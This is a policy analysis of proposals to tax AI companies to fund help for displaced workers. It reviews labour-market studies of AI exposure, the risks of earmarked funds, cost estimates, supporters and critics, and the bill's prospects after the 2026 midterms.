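During the Great Depression, many Americans blamed machines for unemployment and urged Washington to tax labor-saving technology, according to the historian Joseph Thorndike in an extract on TaxProf Blog (2026). Most economists now attribute that unemployment mainly to a collapse in spending, and it largely disappeared during the Second World War even though the machines remained.

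National figures haven't shown mass displacement by AI. Unemployment was 4.4 percent when Muresianu wrote, and he cites Yale Budget Lab research that found the mix of jobs changing much as it did after earlier technologies, such as personal computers. Employers added 115,000 jobs in April 2026, more than the 65,000 economists had expected, according to MediaPost (2026). But a healthy total can hide serious losses in a few occupations, so the more useful studies compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't.

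The best-known evidence of harm comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They compared jobs within the same company, so a bad year for the company couldn't explain the results. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. An update in November 2025 put the drop at 16 percent. Older workers in the same occupations did much better.

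Other causes could explain part of this. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back as interest rates rose, and a company that stops launching new projects may need fewer junior programmers whether or not it uses AI. Comparing jobs within a company doesn't fully rule out these causes.

In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a study that used a national household survey and records of how people use Claude. They found no systematic increase in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their method could have detected an increase of about one percentage point. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though that result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the survey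 data are public, so other economists can check the work.

The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. A company can shrink its junior staff by not replacing people who leave, and a graduate who can't find a first job won't be counted as a laid-off programmer. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found this pattern in data on about 285,000 American companies. Junior employment at companies that adopted AI fell relative to other companies, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than laying more off.

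The largest expense in Kelly's bill would probably be unemployment benefits, which these graduates normally can't claim. The paid service jobs would suit them much better.

Companies expect AI to cause modest job cuts. In a study published in February 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had not affected their company's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

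A 0.7 percent reduction in American private-sector employment would be about 950,000 jobs, or roughly 315,000 a year. American employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year. If all 315,000 workers claimed benefits for 20 weeks, raising their benefits to 75 percent of their old wages would cost about $2.3 billion a year, compared with $33 billion for all claimants. More than nine-tenths of the money would go to people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. They may well deserve better benefits, but it's hard to argue that AI companies in particular owe the money.

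This calculation could quickly become outdated, because all of these studies use data from before much more capable models appeared later in 2026. The executives' forecast is also a net figure, so it leaves out people who lose a job at one company while another hires. Amodei has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which would be far more than the executives expect. Roll Call reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

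In an August 2026 Gallup survey reported by Roll Call, 27 percent of respondents worried that technology could make their job obsolete in the near future. Younger workers worried more. This worry helps explain why politicians are interested in the subject, but the survey doesn't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated.

### Would a dedicated fund protect the money?

Earmarking can make a tax easier to accept, because people can see what it pays for. It also creates a group of beneficiaries who will defend the tax. The *Case for Taxing AI* essay gives the American gasoline tax and the British television license fee as examples.

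Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* identifies the Universal Service Fund as the closest example from the technology industry. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund, which subsidizes telephone and internet service in rural and other underserved areas. It has operated since the 1990s without annual budget approval from Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. This record is good evidence that earmarking can protect a program.

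But the Universal Service Fund also has a shrinking tax base. Companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and customers have moved to internet services whose revenue mostly isn't counted. The rate rose from about 7 percent in 2001 to 36 percent in mid-2025, and phone companies generally pass it on to their customers. The tax base for Kelly's AI-use tax could also shrink if people switched to kinds of AI that the law didn't cover.

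Earmarking can also tie a program's funding to a source that has little to do with how many people need help. The federal Crime Victims Fund gets most of its money from criminal fines, many of them paid by large companies. Deposits fell from about $6.6 billion in fiscal year 2017 to less than $0.5 billion in 2018, even though the number of victims had not suddenly dropped. Congress later reduced how much the fund could spend. The AI Horizon Fund would face a similar risk if AI profits fell while unemployment rose.

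Congress could also offset some of the fund's benefit by cutting other spending on workers. The main federal grants to states for job training came to about $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2024. If the fund spent $5 billion a year on jobs and training and Congress then ended those grants, spending on workers would rise by only about $2.1 billion a year. A rule that the new money must add to existing spending would help, but a later Congress could change it.

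Robb calls the fund a "weird entity," partly because the roadmap didn't explain who would decide how to spend its money. The bill's council partly addresses that concern. Mark Muro, a Brookings Institution researcher, supported using AI profits to pay for job programs but said it wasn't clear how the 2025 version of the fund would work, according to an article on ArcaMax.

Fairly small increases in general taxes could pay for the same programs. The fund might need about $41 billion in an ordinary year. If revenue rose in proportion to the rate, Congress could raise that much by increasing the corporate income tax from 21 percent to a little over 23 percent. It could instead raise the combined payroll tax rate by about a third of a percentage point, although that would make workers more expensive compared with AI. Congress could also pay for the higher unemployment benefits through the existing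 unemployment taxes. The benefits' $33 billion cost would come to $220 per job, spread over about 150 million jobs.

These broader taxes seem a better way to fund unemployment benefits, because the government would have to keep paying the benefits even when revenue from technology companies fell. Using an earmarked tax to fund grants is less risky.

### Who supports taxing AI companies?

Supporters of Kelly's bill include Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Jim McLaughlin, who leads an Arizona local of the food workers' union UFCW. Several former officials also endorsed it, including former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until President Trump fired her in 2025.

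The endorsers' statements show broader support for the spending than for the taxes. Weingarten praises the "Big Tech tax," and Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, wants AI corporations to pay for the help workers get. Raimondo, O'Brien and McEntarfer praise the help for workers without mentioning the taxes, though they may support those too.

AI companies have been more open to new taxes in general than to any specific bill. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested that governments raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income or explore new taxes related to automated labor, according to Bloomberg Tax. Its CEO, Sam Altman, has also called for large tax cuts for workers, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested a token tax and warned billionaires that if they don't support a good AI tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob."

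In the spring, Kelly told Bloomberg Tax about a "number of conversations" he had had with AI companies on how they might contribute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken a public position on his bill, and neither said whether it supported the tax proposals when Fortune covered them in September. Their interests differ because only OpenAI sells ads and so might one day owe the advertising tax.

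Republicans disagree about whether to tax AI companies. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down and send development elsewhere, possibly to China. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad," though he talked more about regulating them. President Trump has said that AI companies should "give something back to the public," according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group. ALEC, whose members include many Republican state legislators, wants Congress to ban federal taxes that discriminate against AI.

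Polls by advocacy groups show majority support for taxing AI. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey by Project 270 in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey by Working Families Power, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers.

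These results probably overstate support for Kelly's bill. Both groups want to influence policy, and the Working Families question combines an unpopular kind of company with a popular use of the money. It also describes a tax on employers who replace workers, which Kelly hasn't proposed. A question that mentioned higher advertising costs for small businesses might get a different answer.

### What could happen after the 2026 elections?

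After Democrats won the midterm elections, investors worried that data center construction would slow (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). The result makes an AI tax more likely to get serious attention in the next Congress, but Democrats don't agree on which one. Senator Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Finance Committee, is promoting his own bills to tax data centers and help displaced workers (Bramwell, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, 2026). Sanders wants public ownership, and Casar wants a large jobs program. In an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog, Casar compared relying only on job training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic." Kelly's bill is less open to that criticism because it would pay for jobs and higher benefits as well as training.

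Trump's veto is a bigger obstacle. A special budget procedure lets the Senate pass taxes and spending with a simple majority, but the president still has to sign the bill, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. His remark about giving something back might leave room for a deal. But his administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, which suggests he might prefer having the government own shares to imposing three new taxes.

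Parts of Kelly's plan could pass separately. Congress has raised unemployment benefits in recessions under presidents of both parties, and Kelly's bill to improve labor market data has Republican co-sponsors. The technology taxes will probably have to wait until at least 2029, when a new president takes office. Roll Call describes Kelly as a much-discussed possible presidential candidate for 2028, so he may campaign on the fund before Congress votes on it.
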